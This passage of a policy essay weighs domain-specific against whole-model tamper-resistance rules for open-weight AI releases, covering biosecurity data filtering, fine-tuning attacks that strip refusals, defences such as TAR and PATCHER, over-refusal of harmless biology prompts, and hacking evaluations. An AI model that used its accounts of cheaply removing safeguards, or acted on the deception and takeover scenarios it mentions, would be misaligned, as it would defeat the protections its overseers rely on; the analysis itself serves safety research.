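| Biomedical Dual-Use | 149 | General virus engineering, measuring the amount of virus in a sample, animal models of severe disease | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | 144 | Immunology, cell biology, how vaccines work, the history of bioweapons policy | Everyone |

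Marshall and colleagues recommend removing the Catastrophe Avoidance material from pretraining data. For the middle set, they want models to refuse the public and answer verified scientists. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because users can train the refusals away, so the developer has to either keep the middle set in the pretraining data or remove it. Keeping it gives everyone detailed help with virus engineering, but removing it takes that help away from every virologist who uses the public model.

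Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that the grades involve subjective judgement. They tested 52 models and found one Catastrophe Avoidance theme on which most models answered every prompt. Even the four most cautious models answered up to 83% of its prompts. Marshall and colleagues call this a blind spot and withhold the theme's name for safety. The result could also mean that developers disagree with SecureBio about whether the theme is dangerous, but outsiders can't judge that without knowing the theme.

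Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the prompts in the two restricted sets, more than any other model, but it also refused almost a quarter of the harmless ones. Most of these were about topics close to the boundary. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio attributes such mistakes to difficult judgements at the edge of risk and expects a clearer definition to reduce them. Some evidence suggests that developers can do better. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the restricted sets rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points.

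Developers have begun to report results on this scale. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a score of 64.6% on the restricted sets, the second highest of 13 models. These scores measure what a model will answer, so they don't show whether a filter removed the knowledge.

### Why a list of organisms is not enough

Maiwald and colleagues defined the boundary of their hazard domain by organism, using nested groups of viruses. This works well for biological sequences, because databases record which organism each one came from, and two developers with the same list of viruses would remove nearly the same data.

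Filtering by official control lists works less well for text. BioTIER tags every restricted prompt that involves a Select Agent, meaning a pathogen or toxin on those lists. Only 82 of the 249 prompts in Catastrophe Avoidance, the most dangerous set, have the tag, compared with 92 of the 149 in the less dangerous Biomedical Dual-Use set. A filter based on the lists would therefore miss two-thirds of the first set and catch most of the second. Many of the most dangerous prompts are about methods, equipment or ways around regulation, and some deliberately avoid naming an organism.

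### Five levels for biological data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts datasets into Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from them.

| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All biological data not listed below | Open |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with usage logs |
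| BDL-2 | Data on how viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Accredited users |
| BDL-3 | Data on transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment in virus families likely to infect humans | Approved uses, in a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants with enhanced transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion, from families likely to cause human pandemics | Pre-screening, in a secure computing environment |

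The controls would apply only to newly created data, so existing public collections would stay open. A release rule could still use the levels, for example by requiring developers to exclude BDL-3 and BDL-4 data from any biological model they publish.

The ranking assumes that training data with laboratory measurements of what a virus does is more dangerous than data with only its sequence. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and say the levels would need revision if this approach generalised well.

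The definitions also leave room for interpretation. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing US research rules for requiring scientists to judge what is "reasonably anticipated" to happen in an experiment, but their own levels cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things. They propose that an independent board turn the levels into objective rules that specify virus families, data types and quantities. Until those rules exist, two developers could classify the same dataset differently.

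### How many harmless documents a filter removes

Even with an agreed line, a filter makes mistakes on both sides of it. Two ratios describe them:

recall = hazardous documents removed / all hazardous documents

precision = hazardous documents removed / all documents removed

In a hypothetical collection of one million documents, 1,000 are hazardous. A classifier scores each document from 0 to 1, and the developer removes every document that scores above a cut-off.

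| Cut-off | Hazardous removed | Harmless removed | Recall | Precision | Harmless lost per hazardous caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 200 | 60% | 75% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 800 | 1,200 | 80% | 40% | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 950 | 8,550 | 95% | 10% | 9 |
| 0.01 | 990 | 32,010 | 99% | 3% | 32 |

Each further lowering of the cut-off loses more harmless documents for every additional hazardous one it catches. Moving it from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 200 more hazardous documents and loses 1,000 more harmless ones, a ratio of 5 harmless documents to each hazardous one. The ratio rises to 49 between 0.5 and 0.1, and to nearly 590 between 0.1 and 0.01.

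At the lowest cut-off, the filter removes only 3.2% of all the harmless documents, but these would tend to be the ones most similar to hazardous material. Suppose that 40,000 of the harmless documents are about virology, vaccines and immunology, and that they account for 80% of the harmless documents removed. Those fields would then lose 64% of their documents, and scores on a general benchmark might hardly change.

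*Deep Ignorance* reports that lowering the classifier's cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.01 raised the share of annealing documents removed from 2% to 5%. The researchers didn't measure precision on the training data. The blocklist's 44% precision comes from a test set in which more than a third of the documents were threat-related, probably a far larger share than on the web. In the pretraining data, the blocklist alone removed 8.42% of documents, and the version with a classifier cut-off of 0.5 removed 0.94%. If 0.94% is close to the true share of threat-related text, the blocklist removed roughly eight harmless documents for each hazardous one.

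A small random sample of those documents includes an article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, a report on oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting code from reverse engineering, all of which a model can do without. The filter also removed research on hepatitis B, possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease and lung transplant rejection, which a medical user might miss.

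A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the cut-off so that the filter removes more text. Rathi and Radford found that even small increases in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. When they removed more text to compensate, larger models could still learn most other subjects from what remained, though performance fell somewhat across the board. A wide safety margin around the hazard domain may therefore do less damage to the general performance of large models.

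### Three meanings of "freely adaptable"

A developer who says users can freely adapt a filtered model could be making any of three claims, and some have stronger evidence than others.

| Claim | How to test it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| General performance is intact | Compare the filtered and unfiltered models on ordinary benchmarks | Measured, with small losses |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated tasks works normally | Train both models on the same unrelated task and compare the results | Partly measured |
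| Fine-tuning in nearby fields works at normal cost | Compare how much training each model needs to reach the same level in, for example, vaccine research | Not measured in the main filtering studies |

The benign fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* tested whether hazardous knowledge returned, but not whether the filtered models learned from the new text as well as the unfiltered model did. Rathi and Radford provide better evidence on this. After the same chat training, their filtered and unfiltered models answered ordinary requests about equally well, although document filtering made later refusal training harder. Neither study tested a specialised task such as legal drafting.

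For nearby fields, the useful measure would be

cost ratio = tokens the filtered model needs / tokens the unfiltered model needs,

where both models have to reach the same score in the field. A ratio of 1 means normal cost. Filtered models start slightly behind in biology, but a starting gap doesn't determine the ratio. It might close after a few hundred papers, or the model might keep struggling because it lacks the concepts those papers take for granted.

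Inside the removed domain, the ratio is closely tied to how hard the removed capability is to recover, so a filter that holds off attackers also hinders a virology group that wants to adapt the model for its own research. The filters on the protein models were so easy to undo that they would hinder neither attackers nor researchers.

Vaccine research lies somewhere between general biology and the removed domain, so its cost ratio depends on where that domain ends. Measuring the ratio would not be hard, because *Deep Ignorance* released both filtered and unfiltered models, which anyone could fine-tune on vaccine papers and compare.

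### The proportionality argument

The main argument for a domain-specific requirement is that a restriction should extend no further than the reason for it. When a model crosses a biology threshold, regulators have a reason to restrict help with biological weapons, but no new reason to restrict translation, tutoring or software development, where open models are useful to many people who have nothing to do with pathogens.

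The same reasoning applies within biology. According to Marshall and colleagues, only a tiny fraction of the tens of millions of published biomedical articles cover matters such as obtaining dangerous pathogens or engineering them to cause pandemics. Bloomfield and colleagues would leave the "vast majority" of biological data in BDL-0, the level with no restrictions. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework for governing such data. Bloomfield and colleagues say more cautiously that the researchers endorsed data controls, and offer the five levels as a way to design them.

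Proportionality is a strong argument against using a model's ability in biology to justify requirements in other domains, such as filtering chemistry content. It is a weaker argument against protecting other safeguards at all. If a model's help with scams does enough harm, that harm could justify its own release condition, whatever the model can do in biology.

A rule that covers only one hazard domain can also lead developers to filter out harmless material. A developer fails the test if the model keeps too much hazardous knowledge, but faces no regulatory penalty for removing harmless virology, so its safest choice is to set a very low cut-off for removing material. To limit this, a rule-maker could also require a minimum score on closely related biology. BioTIER's harmless prompts offer a starting point, but they would need new scoring because a confident wrong answer currently counts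 as success.

### What biosecurity researchers lose

The people who work most closely with a hazard are often trying to prevent it. BioTIER's most restricted set includes predicting which mutations let a virus escape immunity and assessing whether a pathogen could cause a pandemic. Vaccine designers and disease surveillance teams need to do both. A restriction that is proportionate for the public as a whole can still be a heavy burden on a researcher whose entire field falls inside the boundary.

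*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post, applies the data levels to the first months of 2020. Studies of how the virus's spike protein binds to human cells and which mutations evade antibodies might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. Researchers shared the first genome on January 10, and vaccine designers at Moderna and BioNTech were using the early data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting restrictions during a serious outbreak, but an expert panel would have had to lift them before anyone knew how serious COVID-19 was.

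Officials can decide to open a restricted dataset, but someone has to train a filtered model further to restore what it lacks. For a language model, this loss may matter less when a new virus emerges, because papers on the virus would appear after the model was trained. Researchers would have to supply those papers in the prompt with or without filtering, and filtered models can use them. The researchers would still lose the model's background knowledge of related viruses.

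### When a virologist and an attacker do the same thing

A filter can't distinguish a virologist's fine-tuning from an attacker's, so no setting in the public weights can spare the virologist the extra work of restoring the model's capabilities in the domain.

Access to data could separate legitimate users from attackers. Bloomfield and colleagues propose keeping the most sensitive new data in trusted research environments, secure computing systems where approved scientists run their code on the data and can take out only checked results. They argue that publishing biological models would then raise less concern, because attackers without access to the data would find adversarial fine-tuning harder.

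This helps only with future data, and it limits what the virologist can do with the result. Bloomfield and colleagues want these environments to block the export of weights trained on highly hazardous data, so a group could use its adapted model there but could not publish it. Otherwise, one legitimate user who released an adapted model could give everyone the knowledge removed from the original.

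### Useful fragments outside the boundary

If the boundary is narrow, knowledge just outside it may be enough to rebuild what the filter removed. Removing only BioTIER's Catastrophe Avoidance set would leave general methods of virus engineering in the model. Rathi and Radford describe a related weakness in classifiers, which find text about a subject, while a model may gain a dangerous ability partly from text that seems unrelated. In the protein models, for example, training on measurements of non-viral proteins recovered part of the lost ability with viral proteins.

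This objection is serious for a rule that tells developers which documents to remove, but less so for a rule about what the model can do after an attack. If fragments are enough to take the model over the threshold, the model fails and the developer has to widen the filter. The rule can stay narrow while test results determine how much text must be removed. But a wider filter leaves legitimate researchers with less, so releasing a single public model can't fully resolve both this objection and theirs.

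### A fuller version for vetted users

The usual reply is to publish the filtered model and give vetted researchers a fuller one. A developer could make the fuller model by training the filtered one on the missing material or by keeping that material in a removable module. For closed models, *Deep Ignorance* suggests giving trusted users a filtered model connected to a database of dual-use knowledge. The provider could then withdraw access to the database without changing the model.

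*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the security non-profit NTI, proposes matching access to a tool's level of risk and gives guidance on judging whether users are legitimate and verifying their identities. Marshall and colleagues note that institutions in other fields already verify users, but that nobody has done so systematically for AI and biosecurity. Scientists could share their credentials, impostors could fake them, and confirming someone's identity doesn't reveal their intentions.

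Vetted access also restores only part of what legitimate users lose to the filter. If the fuller version runs on the developer's servers, a laboratory can't keep its data in-house, modify the model freely or rely on having it next year. If the developer hands over the weights instead, one leak makes the fuller version permanently public.

Waiting for approval can also delay legitimate work. Bloomfield and colleagues report that committees controlling access to human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to consider a request, and that scientists have found some decisions arbitrary and hard to appeal. They want guaranteed deadlines and independent appeals for requests to access pathogen data. The same protections would matter for access to models, especially if the public version excluded BioTIER's middle set. Few people legitimately need the Catastrophe Avoidance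 material, but virology laboratories routinely use the middle set's methods, and many of them would have to apply for access.

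## Making refusals and other behavioural safeguards survive fine-tuning

Filters, removable modules and vetted access all deal with knowledge that a developer can leave out of the public model. A whole-model requirement would also cover safeguards against misuse that leaving out knowledge can't prevent. For example, a model that refuses to write a message impersonating someone's bank could still write one, because writing genuine bank messages takes the same skill. The developer can only train the model to refuse, and the rule would require it to keep refusing after others have retrained it.

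### How the safeguards are meant to work

In refusal training, the usual method, the developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or has people compare the model's answers and rewards it for the safer ones. *Deep Ignorance* quotes Jain and colleagues (2023), who describe most fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities that further fine-tuning can quickly revive.

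Circuit breaking, the comparison method in the biology filtering experiments, trains a model to keep its internal activity unchanged on harmless text. On harmful text, the training pushes that activity at right angles to its original direction, which is meant to erase the information that later layers need to form an answer.

Neither method prepares the model for an attack on its weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to do so with a method called TAR (tampering attack resistance). They start from a model with an ordinary safeguard and fine-tune a copy as an attacker would. They then measure how unsafe the attacked copy is and adjust the original so that the next attacked copy will be safer. After many rounds, the original should be in a state from which fine-tuning has trouble reaching harmful behaviour. The training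 minimises

λ₁ × average of L_safe(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_ordinary(θ).

Here θ is the set of weights the developer will publish, and attack(θ) is those weights after a simulated attack. L_safe is low when the attacked model still behaves safely, and L_ordinary is low when the published model still handles harmless text well. The two λs weight these losses. Without L_ordinary, the developer could get a low total loss by filling the model with noise, but the model would then be useless as well as resistant to every attack.

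Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR both to protect refusals and to suppress hazardous knowledge. They tested it against up to 28 attacks, reported that it resisted up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps, and concluded that tamper resistance was "a tractable problem".

### What later tests found

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier group's finding that changing the random seed, the training software or the data was enough to overturn the conclusions about TAR's durability.

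*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how many fine-tuning steps it took for protected versions of Llama 3.1 8B to score 60% on the WMDP biology questions. The test used five learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights. At the slowest rate, TAR kept the model below 60% for all 510 steps. At the other four, it lasted an average of 66 to 126 steps. Circuit breaking lasted 23 to 33 steps at those four rates, hardly better than the 10 to 30 steps for the unprotected model, which started closer to 60%.

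That test concerned suppressed knowledge. For refusals, the broadest evidence comes from Hossain and colleagues, who scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how compliant, specific and convincing they were. After the most effective attack on each of their 21 models, every model scored above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst score for Llama 3 8B by 0.12, but even before any attack, the TAR version scored only about 18% on a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model. Some of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

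Larger models were no harder to attack. With 64 harmful examples, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 reached 0.93, while the 8-billion-parameter version reached 0.83. Such attacks were already cheap on earlier models. Toh and Jain cite a study that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200.

Newer defences have the same weakness. Zloczower and colleagues applied six of them to four models and attacked each protected model with the same harmful fine-tuning method at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run used 9,000 harmful examples and lasted 3,375 steps. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.37 on the same 0-to-1 scale. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the six protected versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected version at 0.528.

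One combination did hold. The defence VAA kept the model Zephyr below 0.07 throughout, but Zephyr's general ability score at release was 0.43, compared with 0.66 without the defence. Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting only once, and they can't say whether VAA would have held against a longer attack.

They argue that the underlying problem is that the developer has to settle on a defence before release, while the attacker sees the weights and then decides how long to train. Each defence they reviewed prepares the model for a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a few steps of training. Once the attack goes beyond that limit, nothing keeps the protection working. Simulating a longer attack during preparation doesn't remove the attacker's advantage, because the attacker can train for even longer.

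Casper and colleagues describe the same gap across the field. Papers that propose a defence often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of adversarial examples, but the best defences last for several hundred fine-tuning steps when other researchers test them.

### The strongest recent defence

The most encouraging result is for PATCHER, a method from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). Like TAR, it trains against simulated attacks. TAR needs a fresh simulation for every adjustment to the model, which makes long simulations too expensive. PATCHER runs one attack of 300 steps, records the total change it made to the weights, and reuses that change for the next 1,000 steps of defensive training. If δ is the recorded change, the training minimises

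½ × L_safe(θ + δ) + ½ × L_safe(θ),

so the model learns to refuse both as released and with the attack added on. The cycle of attack and defence repeats 15 times. The whole process takes about 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times with extra chips.

The main tests used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The attacker fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps on 1,000 examples, 200 of them harmful and the rest school maths problems. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model answered after this attack, with ordinary safety training and with PATCHER.

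| Source of the attacker's harmful examples | AdvBench requests | HEx-PHI requests |
|---|---|---|
| The collection used in PATCHER's own training | 56% → 18% | 59% → 27% |
| A second collection | 70% → 37% | 67% → 48% |
| A third collection | 76% → 71% | 71% → 57% |

PATCHER worked best when the attacker's data resembled the data the developer had prepared for. With the third collection, the model still answered 71% of the AdvBench requests. The protection also weakened as the attacker used more examples, and 200 harmful examples is a small attack. Zloczower and colleagues used 45 times as many, but they did not test PATCHER.

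A regulator could not rely on PATCHER for a model near a capability threshold. It reduces the success of an attack that a student could afford, but not to close to zero. That attack is far smaller than the seven-figure one OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss, and the model tested is roughly a hundredth of the size of the larger gpt-oss model.

### Knowledge and propensity

Filtering held up much better than these defences in the biology experiments, but the evidence so far suggests that filtering harmful text in general would not protect refusals.

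Maini and colleagues (2025) and Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models on data with toxic or otherwise harmful text removed, then gave them safety training. According to *Deep Ignorance*, both groups found that these models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. The *Deep Ignorance* team also attacked the models Maini and colleagues released. The filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and prompts containing a few worked examples could also get past their safeguards.

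Maini and Li and their colleagues suggested that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour in order to avoid it, but models that had never learned the hazardous biology were harder to misuse in biology. *Deep Ignorance* therefore proposes a distinction between knowledge and propensity. Knowledge means precise facts, such as which change to a virus had which effect. These facts come from a small share of the training documents, and a model that never sees those documents can't easily work them out. A propensity is a tendency, such as to comply with harmful requests, insult people or deceive them, and it doesn't depend on rare facts. A model trained on novels, news and ordinary arguments has seen plenty of lying, so removing the worst examples doesn't stop it from learning what a lie is.

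This explanation fits the results, but it is a hypothesis. The biology and toxicity experiments used different models, filters and attacks, and any of those differences might account for some of the contrast. A direct test would filter a body of facts and a type of behaviour out of the same model and attack both the same way.

The boundary between knowledge and propensities isn't perfectly clean either. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, read the evidence as showing that filtering works for whole scientific domains but not for propensities or some niche scientific topics. So a filter aimed at factual knowledge won't necessarily last. Many requests that a model should refuse also involve both knowledge and propensities. Advice on laundering money, for example, takes some specialist knowledge as well as a willingness to help, and a filter might remove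 part of the knowledge.

If the hypothesis is right, the most durable method available would help in biology, chemistry and other fields that depend on specialist facts, but it would do little for most of the safeguards that a whole-model requirement adds.

### What durable refusals would cost legitimate users

If someone did invent refusals that no affordable fine-tuning could remove, some people who now adapt open models for good reasons would no longer be able to.

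A drug treatment service may want a model that talks frankly about doses. A moderation team may need thousands of realistic insults to train a detector, and a security company may want a model that explains how a piece of malware works. If the released model refuses these requests, each group needs to fine-tune it to refuse less often. But the rule requires the refusal rate to withstand any fine-tuning within the attacker's budget, so these groups' fine-tuning must also fail when they use the same examples an attacker would.

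Refusals that survive fine-tuning would hinder safety researchers, among others. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* lists the freedom to fine-tune and access to models without refusals among the main ways open weights help research on keeping AI under control. Outside testers also need to remove refusals to find out what a model can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A developer could give testers an unprotected copy, but then the public would again depend on the developer's choice of testers.

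A domain-specific requirement creates a similar conflict, since a filter that hinders attackers also hinders virologists. But that conflict stays within one field, whereas refusals affect medicine, law, fiction, security and politics. People also disagree about what a model should refuse in some of these fields. If fine-tuning could not remove a developer's view of acceptable political satire, users in every country would be stuck with it.

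How much this requirement would interfere with legitimate fine-tuning depends on which safeguards it protects. A company can give a model a warmer tone or shorter answers without weakening any refusal. A short list of protected safeguards, limited to something like refusing to produce sexual content involving children, would conflict with almost no legitimate use. The conflict grows as the list expands, and a rule that protected "every safeguard" without listing them would cover everything the developer has trained the model to avoid.

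More durable refusals would benefit many users. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its product manuals doesn't want the model to become more willing to help with fraud, yet Hossain and colleagues found that even benign fine-tuning raised harmfulness with little loss of ability. Existing defences are better suited to mild tampering than to a determined attack. Hossain and colleagues tested a defence called Booster against an attack limited to 64 steps, with only 2% of the data harmful. Booster, which was tuned against that attack, cut the resulting harmfulness of one 8-billion-parameter model from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of another only from 0.56 to 0.41. A rule-maker could therefore ask for refusals that survive ordinary adaptation, which is far more realistic than asking for ones that survive an attacker. Such a rule would protect against accidents and leave misuse to other measures.

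### Whether a defence can block only harmful changes

The conflict would shrink if a model could accept harmless training but resist harmful training. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) claim to come close to this in *Self-Destructive Language Models*. Their method, SEAM, is meant to make a model lose its capabilities when someone trains it on harmful data.

The idea depends on gradients, the directions in which training moves the weights. Let g_h be the gradient of the model's error on harmful examples and g_b the gradient of its error on ordinary tasks. An attacker's training step moves the weights by −η g_h, where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the error on ordinary tasks changes by about

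−η (g_h · g_b).

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product g_h · g_b is negative, so the change is positive and the model gets worse at ordinary tasks. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients oppose each other. It also raises the model's initial error on harmful examples, which forces the attacker to take more of these damaging steps.

Wang and colleagues report that SEAM models can still learn harmless tasks such as classifying news and solving maths problems. The models stay safe under weak attacks and become unusable under strong ones. But the calculation above describes the weights at release. As training changes the weights, both gradients also change and are not guaranteed to stay opposed.

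Zloczower and colleagues did not test SEAM, but their results for CTRAP, another self-destructive defence, are discouraging. In one run on Zephyr, harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52 while general ability fell only from 0.57 to 0.50, so the attacker ended up with a harmful model that still worked. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports attacks that got models protected by SEAM or TAR to comply with 16% to 96% of harmful requests without any fine-tuning, a gap that improving SEAM's trap would not close.

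PATCHER also offers some evidence of selectivity. Four-fifths of its attack data consisted of maths problems, and the protected models learned the maths about as well as models with ordinary safety training. But neither maths nor news classification is close to the subjects that safeguards cover. A harder test would be whether a protected model could learn to discuss drug doses with patients and still refuse to help someone poison a relative. A whole-model rule would do the most damage to legitimate work in cases like this.

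Rosati, Zeng and colleagues instead gave up on selectivity. Their method, SpecDef, leaves a model's answers almost unchanged but makes further training break the model. At a high enough strength, it withstood every learning rate they tried. But it also stops a hospital from training the model on its shorthand, so people could still run the published weights privately but would lose most of the benefits of adapting them.

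Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can still overcome this defence, restoring fast training with an amount of work that grows only in proportion to the model's size. Their proof covers a broad class of defences that slow training down, including their own. They say such methods could help prevent accidental misuse, but that resisting determined attackers will require a different principle.

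### The case for covering every safeguard

The best argument for requiring tamper resistance across the whole model is that a biology filter doesn't prevent harms that depend on the model's propensities. A model with no knowledge of dangerous viruses can still run a romance scam, write sexual material about a child, or help someone train an AI system to hide what it is doing.

A model that crosses a biology threshold is also likely to be very capable in general. Such a model could deceive thousands of people at once, keeping up a convincing deception for weeks and adapting it to each victim. If high biology scores are a sign of general ability, they are also evidence that every safeguard the public can remove has become more important. This counts against proportionality, the main argument for a narrow rule, which holds that a biology result gives no new reason to restrict anything else.

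People already use modified image models to make sexual abuse images of children. Casper and colleagues also report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. It would be odd for a rule to ignore these harms in order to prevent a biological attack that may never happen.

The stakes could be even higher for loss of control. Developers try to train models to be honest, accept correction and not seek power. These are also propensities, and anyone with the weights can try to train them away. If someone deliberately made a capable model deceptive, it might do damage that they did not intend and could not stop.

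I find the argument about general ability persuasive as a reason to worry, but it is weaker as a reason for this particular trigger.

The abuse images come from image models, which may never cross a biology threshold, so a rule triggered only by that threshold would miss them. A separate rule for image models, including a requirement to filter sexual images out of the training data, would address that harm more directly. For fraud, what matters is how much a new release adds to what scammers can already do with existing open models, which a biology score doesn't measure.

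### A requirement that no known method can meet

An obvious objection to the wide scope is that it amounts to a ban. Every safeguard would have to survive a well-funded attacker, and most of the defences tested so far have failed against much weaker ones. The clearest exception, VAA on Zephyr, greatly reduced the model's general ability and worked only on that model. No known safety method would satisfy the rule, so until someone finds a better one, no developer could expect to publish a model that crosses the threshold.

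A developer who filters biology well may publish the model under a domain-specific requirement, but under a whole-model requirement the same developer fails on refusals anyway and gains nothing by filtering. Besides preventing releases, a whole-model requirement would therefore give the developers it covers less reason to develop filters that others could copy, while developers outside its reach would go on publishing.

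Opponents of restriction also doubt that a ban would target the right models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can strip the safeguards from closed models too, if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. In one experiment, ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough. Closed models therefore need protection as well, but the two cases aren't equal, because a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the data, test the result and close the account. Toh and Jain note that removing safeguards is far cheaper when the weights are public, and that nobody can reverse it.

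Supporters of requiring tamper resistance across the whole model can accept that the rule is a ban on open-weight release and defend it as one. They can argue that if a product is dangerous without its safeguards and nobody can make the safeguards last, keeping it off the market is reasonable. On this view, the lack of a technical solution is the developer's problem, and the ban would end when someone found one.

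Whether that is right depends on how the harms of release compare with the benefits. Toh and Jain report that in 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act later. Models have become much more capable since then, so that conclusion is little help in deciding whether to restrict a model that crosses a threshold today.

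*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* gives one of the few explicit estimates of the damage from open models that significantly help amateurs make bioweapons. It puts that damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary benefits of open release are that large. By its guess, filtering or unlearning might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, which would still leave roughly 33,000 to 50,000 of the 100,000 expected deaths it estimates per year. On these numbers, a ban looks defensible even for a filtered model.

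The essay nevertheless concludes that releasing such models is probably beneficial on balance, based on a roughly 30% chance of an AI takeover and the expectation that open weights would reduce that chance. Someone who thinks a takeover is unlikely, or that open models contribute little to safety research, could use the same estimates to support a ban.

It argues, however, that open release would probably become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. A legislator who wants a ban for that reason could prohibit the open release of models with those abilities. Testing whether a model still refuses to write scams after fine-tuning would add nothing to such a rule.

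## Hazards that rest on general skill, such as hacking

Hacking is an ability, so a domain-specific requirement could in principle treat it like biology, whereas developers can't filter out a model's willingness to help with fraud. But to break into a server, a model reads code, guesses where a flaw might be, writes a program to exploit it, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again, perhaps for hours. A model that repairs an online shop does nearly all the same things. Programming is one of the main reasons people use these models, so few customers would want one that had lost the skill.

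Like biology, hacking involves specialised facts, such as the details of known flaws. But a model with a copy of the software can test its guesses in seconds, whereas testing a guess about a biological virus requires a laboratory.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss compares biology and hacking directly. In separate attempts, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could in each domain. Both times, they started from a nearly finished version of the model and used reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt tasks and strengthens the behavior that earns a reward.

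For biology, they removed gpt-oss's refusals, trained it to use a web browser and collected specialist questions, including WMDP's biology and chemistry sets. In early tests, it trailed human experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. They therefore had o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert errors into published protocols, then trained gpt-oss to spot the errors.

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on unwritten laboratory know-how and lost on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It did worse than the experts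 at debugging protocols. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but the others hadn't been fine-tuned, so its true lead was probably smaller.

For hacking, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or decodes a file to find a hidden string. The model had a terminal with hacking tools and a browser that blocked sites with the solutions. OpenAI then tested it on professional-level puzzles and five simulated computer networks, four of which the company rated as easy. Scores on the professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On the networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

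Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, but neither helped with hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of hacking attempts, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Most of its failures came from misjudging time limits, misusing its tools, ignoring hints and giving up on promising approaches, which have little to do with security.

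Other methods, such as imitating a stronger model's solutions, added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching downloaded code for flaws, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either domain. The hacking result could be an underestimate, because the training data contained no newly discovered flaws in real software and the tools around the model were simple. If the model's main weakness was in long, practical computer work, every improvement in that kind of work, which developers were already pursuing for ordinary customers,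 would also make it better at hacking.

### What open models could do a year later

By the autumn of 2026, open models could carry out attacks far beyond the ability of gpt-oss. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American assessment, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the best US models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders and did not penalise noisy attacks, so this result doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

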